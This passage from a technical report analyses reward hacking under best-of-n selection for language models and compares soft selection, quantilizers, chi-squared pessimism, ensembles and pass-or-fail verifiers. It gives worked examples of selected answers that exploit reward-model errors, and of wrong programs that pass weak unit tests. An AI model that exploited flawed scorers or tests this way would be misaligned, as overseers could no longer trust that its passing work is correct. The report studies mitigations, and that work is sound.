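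An operator can remove this weakness by replacing each score with its rank among the base policy's answers, a number between 0 and 1. The top answer's weight is then at most $e^{1/\lambda}$ and every competitor's is at least 1, so the probability ratio is at most

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-1/\lambda}}.$$

At λ = 1 and n = 100, this expression equals 2.7. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) proves that its log also bounds the KL divergence from the base policy. The drawback of ranks is that they discard the size of the differences between scores. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, soft selection on raw scores barely changes the base policy, while selection on ranks favours the top answers as strongly as on any other prompt.

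### One peak or several

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how true reward changes as selection gets stronger. They convert proxy rewards to ranks and treat true reward as a function of rank. Their theorem has two main conditions, both of which best-of-n meets. Stronger selection must always raise the odds of a higher-ranked answer against a lower-ranked one, and the rate at which the log density changes with selection strength must increase continuously with rank.

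The theorem shows that expected true reward has at most one turning point, so it either rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

The theorem is stated for every bounded, non-negative true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose answers are good (true reward 1) between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and bad (true reward 0) everywhere else. Under best-of-n, expected true reward rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 near n = 45 and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The gold score in the sponge riddle followed a similar pattern.

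For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking, for example if it rises with rank and then falls among the top few per cent. True reward averaged over many prompts may well follow this pattern.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose a rule with only one, called Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. The probability ratio at rank u is

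$$(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

Best-of-Poisson multiplies an output's probability under the base policy by at most μ + 1, which is also the average number of samples it draws, so Taylor's harm bound holds with this average in place of n. Its KL divergence from the base policy is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average rank.

Best-of-n was already close to optimal by this measure, so in practice Best-of-Poisson mostly offers finer control over selection strength. For instance, setting μ = 0.5 gives a strength between that of one sample and two. Best-of-Poisson still always returns the top-scoring candidate, and in Khalaf and colleagues' experiments its true reward also rose and then fell.

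Their second proposal, HedgeTune, searches for the setting at which stronger selection stops helping. In soft best-of-n, lowering the temperature λ raises 1/λ. As 1/λ increases, the expected true reward of a batch changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true reward, with each candidate weighted by its chance of selection. Lowering the temperature helps as long as this covariance is positive on average across batches, and the average is zero when expected true reward peaks.

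To estimate this point, HedgeTune needs answers that have both a proxy reward and a true reward, but not the language model's probabilities. It converts the proxy rewards to ranks and solves numerically for the best n, λ or μ. If the curve has several turning points, the solver could return a trough, so an operator should also plot the whole curve.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial flaw. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and scored them with a reward model. They set the true reward equal to this score except among the top-scoring answers, where true reward fell as the score rose. When the flaw covered the top 5% of answers and n was about 50 or more, soft selection at the best temperature earned about 10% more true reward than hard best-of-n with the same number of samples.

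The proxy errors in the second test were less artificial. Khalaf and colleagues took 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and used an established reward model as the gold reward. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, flipping a quarter of the labels in some training sets. When gold reward rose and then fell as selection strengthened, tuning n or μ reached the peak, as did soft selection at a well-chosen temperature. The best setting was the base policy, with no selection, when the proxy was misleading throughout.

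### When softening helps

If the reward model is accurate, soft selection only wastes samples. With normally distributed quality, soft selection at λ = 1 gains about 1 standard deviation no matter how large n is, while hard best-of-100 gains 2.51.

Aminian and colleagues compare the two rules when the reward model has errors. They bound the *regret*, the gap in true reward between the best possible answer and the answers a rule returns, with rewards converted to ranks. As n grows without limit, their bounds become

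$$\text{soft: }\sqrt{\varepsilon_\lambda}\,\big(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C^*}\big)+\lambda\log C^*,\qquad \text{hard: }\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\max}}\,\big(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C^*}\big).$$

Here $C^*$ is 1 divided by the base policy's probability of the truly best answer, and $\hat C$ is the same for the answer the reward model scores highest. The term $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest squared error on any answer, and $\varepsilon_\lambda$ is a kind of average squared error that gives more weight to large errors as λ falls. Softening therefore replaces the worst error in the bound with something closer to a typical one, but adds $\lambda\log C^*$. If large errors are rare, the soft bound can be lower.

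However, soft selection's lower upper bound on regret doesn't show that it performs better. With unlimited samples, hard selection returns the answer the reward model scores highest, and its regret is the error $d$ on that answer. If the base policy writes this answer with probability $p$, the mean squared error is at least $pd^2$ and $\hat C$ is $1/p$. The first term of the soft bound is then at least $\sqrt{pd^2}\cdot\sqrt{1/p}=d$. The soft bound is therefore never lower than hard selection's actual regret, so the evidence for softening has to come from experiments and worked examples.

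Aminian and colleagues ran such an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter generator, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and a language model as the judge of harmlessness. With a weak reward model, hard selection got worse at large N, up to 256, and softening the selection reduced the decline. But using a strong reward model helped far more than softening. It raised scores from about 0.5 to over 0.8, while all the scores with the weak model lay between roughly 0.48 and 0.52.

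Drawing fewer samples can also work better than softening. In the earlier example of severe errors with an inflated score of 4, hard best-of-1,000 has an average true reward of roughly −1.8. Softening at the best temperature, about 0.8, raises this to about 0.9. Choosing 50 of the 1,000 samples at random and returning the best of them gives 1.9. A small batch usually doesn't contain the bad answer, whereas softening makes that answer less likely by spreading probability over many mediocre ones.

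Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection on their simulated robot with 75 candidates per decision. They set the temperature relative to the typical spread of scores within a batch. The table gives the best setting they found for each kind of simulator error.

| Simulator error | Temperature, as a share of the spread | Safe completion, hard → soft | Runs with a violation, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
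| Arm responds too weakly | 1/16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 1/8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Misplaced objects | 1/2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

A temperature of twice the spread lost most of the benefit. Khattar and colleagues call soft selection a modest mitigation, but even that may overstate its effect. With 600 runs per setting, a four-point gain is only about 1.5 standard errors if the runs are independent, and the researchers chose the best of four temperatures on the same cases they report. Two of the soft results also beat the 49.8% that hard selection achieved with an accurate simulator, so if the gains are real, soft selection may be compensating for flaws in the scoring formula as well as errors in the simulator.

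### Weighting several scores

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) applies soft selection to a weighted sum of several scores. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". The scores can come from reward models or from the log-probabilities that language models give to an answer. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the temperature, so fitting the weights also sets the softness. Wang and colleagues fit the weights by gradient ascent on the true reward of a small calibration set. HedgeTune is roughly the special case with a single score whose weight can't be negative.

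In one experiment, a model answered multiple-choice science questions with images, helped by an artificial scorer whose accuracy the researchers controlled. They fitted the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. When they didn't allow negative weights, a poor scorer's weight fell to zero, and performance returned to about what the model achieved alone. Allowing negative weights made a scorer less accurate than random guessing useful, because the answer it scored highest was usually wrong. A real reward model is unlikely to be wrong so consistently.

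In another experiment, four small language models scored up to 200 solutions to each school maths problem. Soft selection using a fitted weighted combination of their scores usually beat best-of-n using any single model's score or the plain sum. Returning the candidate with the highest combined score worked even better, so the gain came from the better score rather than from randomness. When the weakest model wrote the solutions, the fit gave the strongest model a weight of 33.9 and the weakest about zero, so much of the improvement probably came from learning which scorer to trust.

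Extra scorers help much less if they make the same mistakes. In the longer version of the paper, Wang and colleagues analyze a yes-or-no case with equally good scorers and normally distributed evidence. If one scorer is right 84% of the time, ten independent ones together are right 99.9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between scorers, ten are right 91% of the time, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 92%.

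Khattar and colleagues used the same approach to refit the weights on safety and progress in their robot's score. On the hardest human-safety tasks with the over-responsive arm, safe completions under soft selection rose from 34 to 43 out of 50. But with the under-responsive arm, safe completion over all test cases fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. For misplaced objects, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose slightly. The weights for the two arm errors came from only three tasks, which may not have resembled the rest.

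### Tuning without the true reward

HedgeTune and SLOP both need the true reward for calibration, and an operator who could measure it for every answer would select with it directly. Khalaf and colleagues reply that calibration happens only once, so an operator can use an expensive judge on a sample of answers and the cheap proxy from then on. Wang and colleagues note that for tasks with definite answers, reference solutions to the calibration problems are enough.

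An operator who has only people's preferences to go on can try several settings and keep the one people like best. Khalaf and colleagues suggest an ordinary search of this kind. But detecting that people prefer one setting to another 55% of the time takes nearly 800 comparisons, for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level.

These replies work for common errors on prompts like those in the calibration set. They do little about rare errors, because a set of 200 prompts with 100 answers each has only a 2% chance of including an answer that the base policy produces once in a million draws.

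*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a rule for λ that needs no true reward. For scores between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n stays within ε nats of its target if

$$\lambda\ge\frac{1}{\log(1+4n\varepsilon)}.$$

For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the temperature should be at least 0.27. However, the target distribution is weighted by the proxy reward, so this minimum controls sampling error but not errors in the proxy.

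If the scores are ranks, one can also choose the temperature λ from a limit on harm, without using the true reward. With many samples and λ = 0.1, soft selection makes no answer more than about 10 times as likely as it was before selection, the same ceiling as a 0.1-quantilizer. The selected answer's average rank is 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer and 0.909 for best-of-10.

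## Pessimistic selection and whether best-of-n is optimal

A *pessimistic* selection rule gives up some proxy reward to limit the harm done if the reward model is badly wrong about some answers. Two papers reach different conclusions about whether best-of-n needs replacing with such a rule. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n can fall well short of the best achievable true reward even with an ideal choice of n. A year later, Sriraman and Block proved that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal. The theorems don't contradict each other, because the papers use different definitions of reward-model error and of success.

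### Coverage and the cost of errors

Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward on answers from the base policy. They then ask how close selection can come to some better policy P, such as one that returns only correct answers. This depends on *coverage*, meaning how much probability the base policy D gives to the good answers. They express it as P's average probability ratio over its own answers:

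$$C=\sum_y P(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{D(y)}.$$

A high C means poor coverage. If 1% of the base policy's answers are correct and P returns only those, in their original proportions, then C is 100.

For any selection method, Huang and colleagues can construct a case in which its true reward falls short of P's by at least ¼ε√C. No amount of sampling removes this gap, because it comes from the reward model's errors. For best-of-n, they prove that the gap is at most a constant times

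$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n},$$

where rewards run from 0 to R. The part that shrinks with n reflects answers that P makes much more than n times as likely, which best-of-n can't do. The part that grows with n reflects errors in the scores. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the selected answers is at most ε times the square root of their average probability ratio. For best-of-n that average is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so best-of-100 can magnify ε about sevenfold.

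Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except one in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the top score of 1. The model's root-mean-square error, ε, is 0.01. Best-of-100 returns a worthless answer 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that losses can grow in proportion to ε√n, up to logarithmic factors, but they don't prove that true reward falls for every reward model.

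The best n balances the two parts and leaves a gap proportional to (Cε²)^{1/3}, again ignoring logarithms. With R = 1, C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this expression equals 0.22, compared with 0.10 for ε√C. If the reward model becomes ten times as accurate (ε = 0.001), ε√C falls to 0.01, but the best-of-n expression falls only to 0.046. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no choice of n improves on this dependence on ε.

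Best-of-n does much better if P's *highest* ratio is also small, because a batch somewhat larger than that ratio almost certainly contains an answer as good as P's. Best-of-n's gap is then close to ε times the square root of the highest ratio. A policy that returns only correct answers, in their original proportions, has the same ratio for all of them, so its highest and average ratios are equal. The highest ratio can be far larger than the average for a policy that favours a few excellent answers among many good ones.

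### The chi-squared rule

Since a policy's average ratio limits how much the reward model's errors can cost, Huang and colleagues penalize that ratio directly. Their rule looks for the policy with the highest average score minus β(C − 1)/2, where C is now the selected policy's own average ratio and β sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity (C − 1)/2 is a version of the *chi-squared divergence* from the base policy. The solution multiplies the base probability of an answer with score r by

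$$w(r)=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

where the cut-off λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A quantilizer's ratio is flat above its cut-off, while this one rises in a straight line.

If scores under the base policy are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.02, the cut-off is 0.8, and the ratio rises from 0 at the cut-off to 10 at the top score. The average rank is 0.933, which is between those of best-of-10 (0.909) and the 0.1-quantilizer (0.95). Both of those methods also have a maximum ratio of 10.

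To sample from this policy, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw n answers, score them, and find the λ at which w averages 1 over the batch.
2. Go through a second batch of n answers one at a time. Accept an answer with score r with probability (r − λ)/(R − λ), or never if r is below λ.
3. Return the first accepted answer. If the batch runs out, return one more draw from the base policy.

In the example, the algorithm accepts half of the answers that score 0.9, and it needs ten draws on average to accept an answer. A larger n brings the output distribution closer to the target policy but doesn't change the target. For a fixed β, true reward can therefore decline towards a floor as n grows if it starts above it, but the floor itself doesn't fall.

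With β close to ε/√C, the gap shrinks to a constant times ε√C, which matches the best that any method can guarantee. This takes on the order of R√C/ε samples. In the example with C = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,000, compared with about 460 for best-of-n at its best setting, ignoring constants and logarithms. But an operator knows neither C nor ε, so β needs tuning too.

Taylor's harm bound also applies to the target policy, because no answer can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely. A KL divergence penalty instead gives the exponential weights that soft best-of-n converges to, which can make an answer nearly $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are 11 and about 22,000.

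### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested both rules on school maths problems (GSM8K), competition maths problems (MATH), and college maths and chemistry questions (MMLU). They generated about 20,000 answers per question and used reward models with 1.4 billion to about 8 billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to a single unselected answer from Mistral-7B, an open language model. The last column covers 11 combinations of language model and task.

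| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Chi-squared rule | Combinations where best-of-8,192 was more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −12.1% | +4.2% | 0 of 11 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22.5% | +25.4% | 1 of 11 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58.3% | +57.3% | 7 of 11 |
| ArmoRM (about 8 billion) | +63.7% | +53.2% | 7 of 11 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 was less accurate than no selection in 9 of the 11 combinations. With the two strongest reward models, it usually matched or beat the chi-squared rule, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues report the chi-squared rule at the best β they found but keep n at 8,192, which favours the chi-squared rule. They acknowledge that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well as the chi-squared rule.

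They suggest this is because an answer to these questions is either right or wrong, so the ideal policy returns the correct answers in their original proportions, which is the favourable case for best-of-n. The experiments therefore don't test the situation where the theory predicts a large difference. A small trial with 128 open-ended prompts was too noisy to distinguish the two rules.

Pessimism can hurt when the scorer is good, as one GSM8K question shows. ArmoRM scored one of Gemma-2-2B's correct answers above all of its wrong ones, so with enough samples, best-of-n would always answer that question correctly. The chi-squared rule spreads its choice over lower-scoring answers to protect against errors that ArmoRM doesn't make on this question.

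### Why win rate changes the verdict

Sriraman and Block judge selection by its true win rate against the base policy. As an earlier section explained, best-of-n's true win rate can fall below its proxy win rate by at most nδ, where δ is the reward model's error rate on pairs of base-policy answers. A pair counts as half an error when only the reward model or only the true reward sees a tie. To compare best-of-n with a better policy P, they also need a measure of coverage, and they use the *E_M-divergence*:

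$$E_M(P)=\sum_y \max\big(0,\ P(y)-M\,D(y)\big).$$

This is the share of P's probability that exceeds a cap of M times the base probability, so no policy that respects the cap can reproduce it. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n's win rate trails P's by at most a constant times

$$n\,\delta\log(1/\delta)+E_{n/\log(1/\delta)}(P).$$

They also prove that every method must in some case fall short by at least a constant times the minimum of Mδ + E_M(P) over M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor. This result allows for scorer errors, whereas Gui and colleagues' optimality result assumed a perfect scorer and concerned win rate at a given KL divergence.

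An example shows why the two papers reach different conclusions. Suppose ordinary answers have true rewards spread between 0 and 0.1, and one answer in 1,000 is worth 1. With a perfect scorer, best-of-100 wins 99.0% of comparisons with the base policy. A policy that always returned the rare answer would win 99.95%, so best-of-100 has almost no room to improve its win rate. But it finds the rare answer only 9.5% of the time, so its expected reward is about 0.18 instead of 1. The operator would have to draw thousands of samples to close that gap, and with an imperfect scorer, each increase in n adds chances to select an overrated answer. Huang and colleagues' hard cases depend on rare answers of this kind, and Sriraman and Block point out that such answers hardly affect the win rate.

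Assuming that one measure of error is small doesn't imply that the other is. Doubling every score leaves δ unchanged but can make ε large. Tiny random errors in the scores of nearly equal answers barely increase ε but can reverse many of the comparisons counted in δ.

When all rewards are either 0 or 1, the win rate is one half plus half the gain in accuracy, so the papers measure the same thing and agree that tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal. In this setting, Sriraman and Block's guarantee requires the reward model's scores to be binary too. A model with fine-grained scores ranks some answers above others that have the same true reward, and each such pair counts as half an error. These half-errors alone bring δ to at least 1/4, which makes the guarantee useless even for a model that scores every correct answer above every incorrect one.

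Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural goal, because people usually supply only comparisons and nobody observes a numerical true reward. This is a good argument for judging chat answers but a poor one for controlling harm, because a win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one. If 1% of the selected answers become disastrous, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point. Sriraman and Block also prove in their appendix that a small δ does not limit the loss in expected reward when rewards have no upper limit. Best-of-n's optimality on win rate therefore gives little assurance against rare, severe failures.

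### A quantilizer under another name

Best-of-n still overoptimizes on Sriraman and Block's measure, since the nδ term grows with every extra sample. They propose a variant that chooses the policy π with the highest value of

$$\text{average score of }\pi\;-\;R\,E_M(\pi).$$

The solution is exactly a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Suppose a policy makes some answer more than M times as likely as the base policy does. Each unit of probability above that cap adds at most R to the score and R to the penalty, so it can't raise the total. Moving it to an answer below the cap incurs no penalty and can't lower the total. The best policy therefore stays within the cap, and by Taylor's quantilizer theorem, sampling from the top 1/M of the base policy's probability gives the highest average score under such a cap. Sriraman and Block derive the same rule in their Lemma 1, though they don't cite Taylor.

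A penalty larger than R gives the same solution, but a much smaller one can remove the cap. If the highest score exceeds the cut-off score by more than the penalty, the optimal solution puts extra probability on the top answer, which can then become far more than M times as likely.

In practice, they draw n answers and return one at random from the top n/M (rounded up). This is the top-k rule from earlier in the report. Its win rate, measured by the reward model's scores, is within 1/n of the ideal quantilizer's.

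Unlike with best-of-n, errors can now lower the win rate by at most Mδ, however many samples the operator draws. Suppose δ is 1%. A random pick from the top 10 of 100 has a proxy win rate of 94.6%, so its true win rate is at least 84.6%. With the top 1,000 of 10,000, the guarantee rises slightly, to 85.0%. Best-of-100 has a proxy win rate of 99.0%, but its error bound is 100 points, so it has no guarantee.

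This variant stops extra samples from making reward hacking worse, though Sriraman and Block describe it as eliminating reward hacking. A quantilizer can still return flawed answers up to M times as often as the base policy, and setting M too high causes the same problem as a large n. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when performance doesn't need to hold up as n grows, since their variant performs similarly and M also needs tuning.

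They also prove that, even with the best β, the chi-squared rule can fall short of P's win rate by any multiple of the quantilizer's shortfall. One disadvantage of the rule on this measure is that it depends on the size of the scores, so stretching the top scores changes which answers it favours even though the ranking, and therefore δ, stays the same.

The guarantee weakens when the opponent is a different model, as in benchmarks that compare answers with GPT-4's. If the opponent makes some answers up to L times as likely as the base policy does, the loss from errors grows by a factor of L, and the sampling term grows from 1/n to √(M/n). For long texts from another model, L could be enormous. Sriraman and Block say that a similar assumption about the better policy P is unlikely to hold for long answers.

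### Marking down doubtful answers

The chi-squared rule and the quantilizer limit how far the whole distribution moves, regardless of which scores are wrong. Another form of pessimism lowers the reward model's score for individual answers where that score seems likely to be wrong.

Ensembles are an early version of this idea. An operator trains several reward models and uses their lowest score, or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Like the combined scores in the previous section, an ensemble helps less when its members make the same mistakes, as models trained on the same comparisons may do. Coste and colleagues published *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* in 2023, and two months later Eisenstein and colleagues wrote in their own title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

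Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, look for unfamiliar answers instead of disagreement. In reinforcement learning, an agent can earn a bonus for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly, since poor prediction suggests that the situation is new. Their method, called *caution*, turns this bonus into a penalty. They train a small network on typical answers from the base policy to predict the reward model's internal activations. They then subtract a multiple of the network's squared prediction error from each answer's score and return the answer with the highest adjusted score.

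They tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model, drawing up to 512 answers per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions, so the harder MATH-500 problems and the mixed reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard were outside its training distribution. Each table cell gives the peak accuracy over all n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
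|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both (caution) | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline in accuracy and raised its peak. The table shows that accuracy with caution still fell slightly after the peak, although Yu and colleagues describe it as rising steadily with n.

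Selecting by familiarity alone did nearly as well as caution on GSM8K and better on the other two tasks. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing typical answers and giving less weight to a poor reward model, rather than from correcting its scores. Format may explain some of this. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong and ignored the required format, and caution moved it to 996th. In another, caution raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. The experiments used a single weak reward model, so they don't show how much caution would add to a strong one.

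A larger predictor had about half the prediction error of the best small one but a lower peak accuracy, 80.3% compared with 82.7%. Yu and colleagues think the larger network also learned to predict unfamiliar answers well, so its errors no longer distinguished them from familiar ones. Predicting the activations of a randomly initialized network, as the original technique does, did not improve peak accuracy over the reward model alone.

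Yu and colleagues criticize Huang and colleagues' chi-squared rule as too conservative, because it restrains every departure from the base policy equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong. The ArmoRM example supports this criticism, as does the rule's failure to clearly beat well-tuned best-of-n. But the chi-squared rule has a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognizing the reward model's errors. Yu and colleagues' proof that caution beats best-of-n applies only to a simplified setting where true reward is a linear function of an answer's features, and it requires strong additional conditions.

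Caution is best-of-n with a different score, so the upper bound on harm still rises with every extra sample. Its penalty helps when the reward model's worst errors are on answers that look unusual. A harmful answer written in a familiar style could avoid the penalty and keep its high score.

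## Selection against pass-or-fail checks

Reward models give graded scores, but many tasks have a check that an answer either passes or fails. Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Answer matching compares a final result with a known solution. A proof checker checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. A system that keeps sampling until an answer passes such a check is an exact quantilizer.

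### Sampling until an answer passes

Let s be the *pass rate*, the chance that a single draw from the base policy passes. The system returns a passing answer y if y comes up on the first draw, on the second after one failure, on the third after two failures, and so on. If D(y) is the base probability of y, the total is

$$D(y)\big[1+(1-s)+(1-s)^2+\dots\big]=\frac{D(y)}{s}.$$

A system that draws answers until one passes the check never returns a failing answer. If passing answers have a total probability of s under the base policy, each becomes 1/s times as likely, so this is Taylor's rule with q = s. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the result in *ROC-n-reroll* as the base policy conditioned on passing, and note that getting a passing answer takes 1/s draws on average.

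A system might instead draw a fixed batch of n and pick at random among the answers that pass, or among all of them if none does. A passing answer's probability ratio is then

$$\frac{1-(1-s)^n}{s},$$

which is never more than n or 1/s. With a pass rate of 14.5%, the ratio is 3.7 at n = 5, 6.6 at n = 20 and 6.9 at n = 100, and no number of samples raises it above 6.9. With graded scores and no ties, best-of-100 would make the top answers 100 times as likely. The KL divergence also levels off, at log(1/s), as in the earlier example with two possible answers. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, describe a similar plateau, a "saturation regime" in which letting the policy move further from the base policy no longer changes its accuracy.

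The plateau disappears if the system ranks the passing answers by a second score. Khattar and colleagues tried a stricter rule of this kind on their simulated robot, and it let through more unsafe actions as the number of candidates grew.

Here q is the pass rate, which depends on the problem, so the operator doesn't choose it. Suppose one in a million programs from the base policy contains a hidden security flaw. On a problem where one program in ten passes, at most one accepted program in 100,000 contains the flaw. Where only one in 10,000 passes, the limit is 1%. Sampling until something passes therefore has its weakest guarantee on the hardest problems. An operator who wants a firmer limit can stop after n draws, which makes a flawed output at most n times as likely as under the base policy.

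Training can lead to the same distribution. Dorner and colleagues prove that as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning shrinks, the optimal policy for a pass-or-fail reward approaches the base policy conditioned on passing, though training may not reach that optimum in practice.

### How many accepted answers are correct

Three rates determine how far to trust an answer that passes:

- p, the base success rate, is the chance that a single draw is correct.
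- t, the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that pass.
- f, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that pass.

A draw is correct and passes with probability tp, and it is wrong and passes with probability f(1 − p). The pass rate s is the sum of the two, so the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a check passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, the share of passing answers that are correct is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.045), or 69%. If it is right 0.1% of the time, the share is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.04995), or about 2%. Neither figure depends on the number of samples, so drawing more only raises the chance that at least one passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of returning a correct answer from $n$ draws is this share multiplied by $1-(1-s)^n$,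 where $s$ is the chance that a single draw passes.

| Draws | p = 10%: correct | p = 10%: wrong | p = 10%: none passes | p = 0.1%: correct | p = 0.1%: wrong | p = 0.1%: none passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 85.5% | 0.1% | 5.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 16.9% | 45.7% | 0.5% | 22.6% | 77.0% |
| 20 | 66.0% | 29.7% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 35.1% |
| 100 | 69.0% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 97.5% | 0.5% |

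On the harder problem, persistence mostly replaces "no answer" with a wrong answer.

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is 20 in this example. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.6% at p = 10%, and below about one in 19,000 at p = 0.1%. If the check also rejected half of the correct answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct at p = 10% would drop from 69% to 53%, and drawing more answers would not raise it again.

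### Weak models and imperfect tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling for programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, first posted as "Inference Scaling fLaws"). They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with a few unit tests each, for which other researchers had already written much larger test suites. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the larger suite. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also converted every number to a whole number, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

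Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often. In many cases, a weak model's passing programs were less accurate than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no amount of sampling would let the weak model match GPT-4o. Much of the error came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

The formula explains part of the gap, since a lower p gives a lower share of correct answers even when f is the same. Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs pass more often (a higher f), perhaps because their bugs are subtler. Strong models still do better in Stroebl and colleagues' results because they write fewer wrong programs.

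### When a wrong answer has a cost

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −C, and no answer 0. Sampling has positive expected value on a given problem only if the odds that an accepted answer is correct are better than C to 1. In the 10% example the odds are about 2.2 to 1, so sampling is worthwhile at C = 2 but not at C = 4. Ignoring computation, the best policy for any single problem is therefore either to sample until something passes or not to try.

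An intermediate number of attempts can be best when an operator faces a mixture of easy and hard problems and can't tell which are which. The easy ones mostly pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It solves 58% of tasks with probability 0.87 per attempt and the rest with probability 0.13, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. The share of accepted programs that are wrong rises from 16% with one attempt per task to 28% with unlimited attempts. With these figures, the best number of attempts is two when C = 1 and one when C = 2, and when C is above about 5 it is best to make none.

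Their experiment gave similar results. They drew 200 programs per task, shuffled the order 1,000 times, and recorded the average reward for each possible number of attempts. At C = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. At low values of C, it was much higher for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They also note that they don't know the real value of C for any application, and that they used human-written tests, which a deployed system would rarely have.

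### Error rates of real checks

Recent papers use "false-positive rate" for two different quantities. One is f, the share of wrong answers that pass. The other is the share of passing answers that are wrong. This second rate also depends on how often the model answers correctly, so a value measured on one model's output may not hold for another's.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measures f, the share of incorrect programs that pass the tests, for programming problems. Adding generated tests lowered the average f from 8.27% to 2.11%, and the number of problems with f above 5% fell from 81 to 27. If every problem had the average f, and p, the share of all programs that are correct, were 10%, the share of accepted programs that are correct would rise from 57% to 84%. At p = 0.1%, it would rise only from 1.2% to 4.5%. On 134 of 257 problems, the new tests also rejected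 some programs that the researchers had used as correct examples.

The other quantity depends heavily on how strict the second check is. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), the researchers submitted 216 bug fixes that had passed a benchmark's tests to the programming site LeetCode, whose full hidden tests rejected four of them, or 1.85%. The rate appears to be higher for larger software projects. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, runs only some of each project's tests. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), running all of them shows that 7.8% of passing fixes are wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests aimed at plausible but incorrect fixes. These tests rejected 19.78% of the fixes that had passed and cut the top system's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of those rejections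 could be mistakes, as with the generated tests above.

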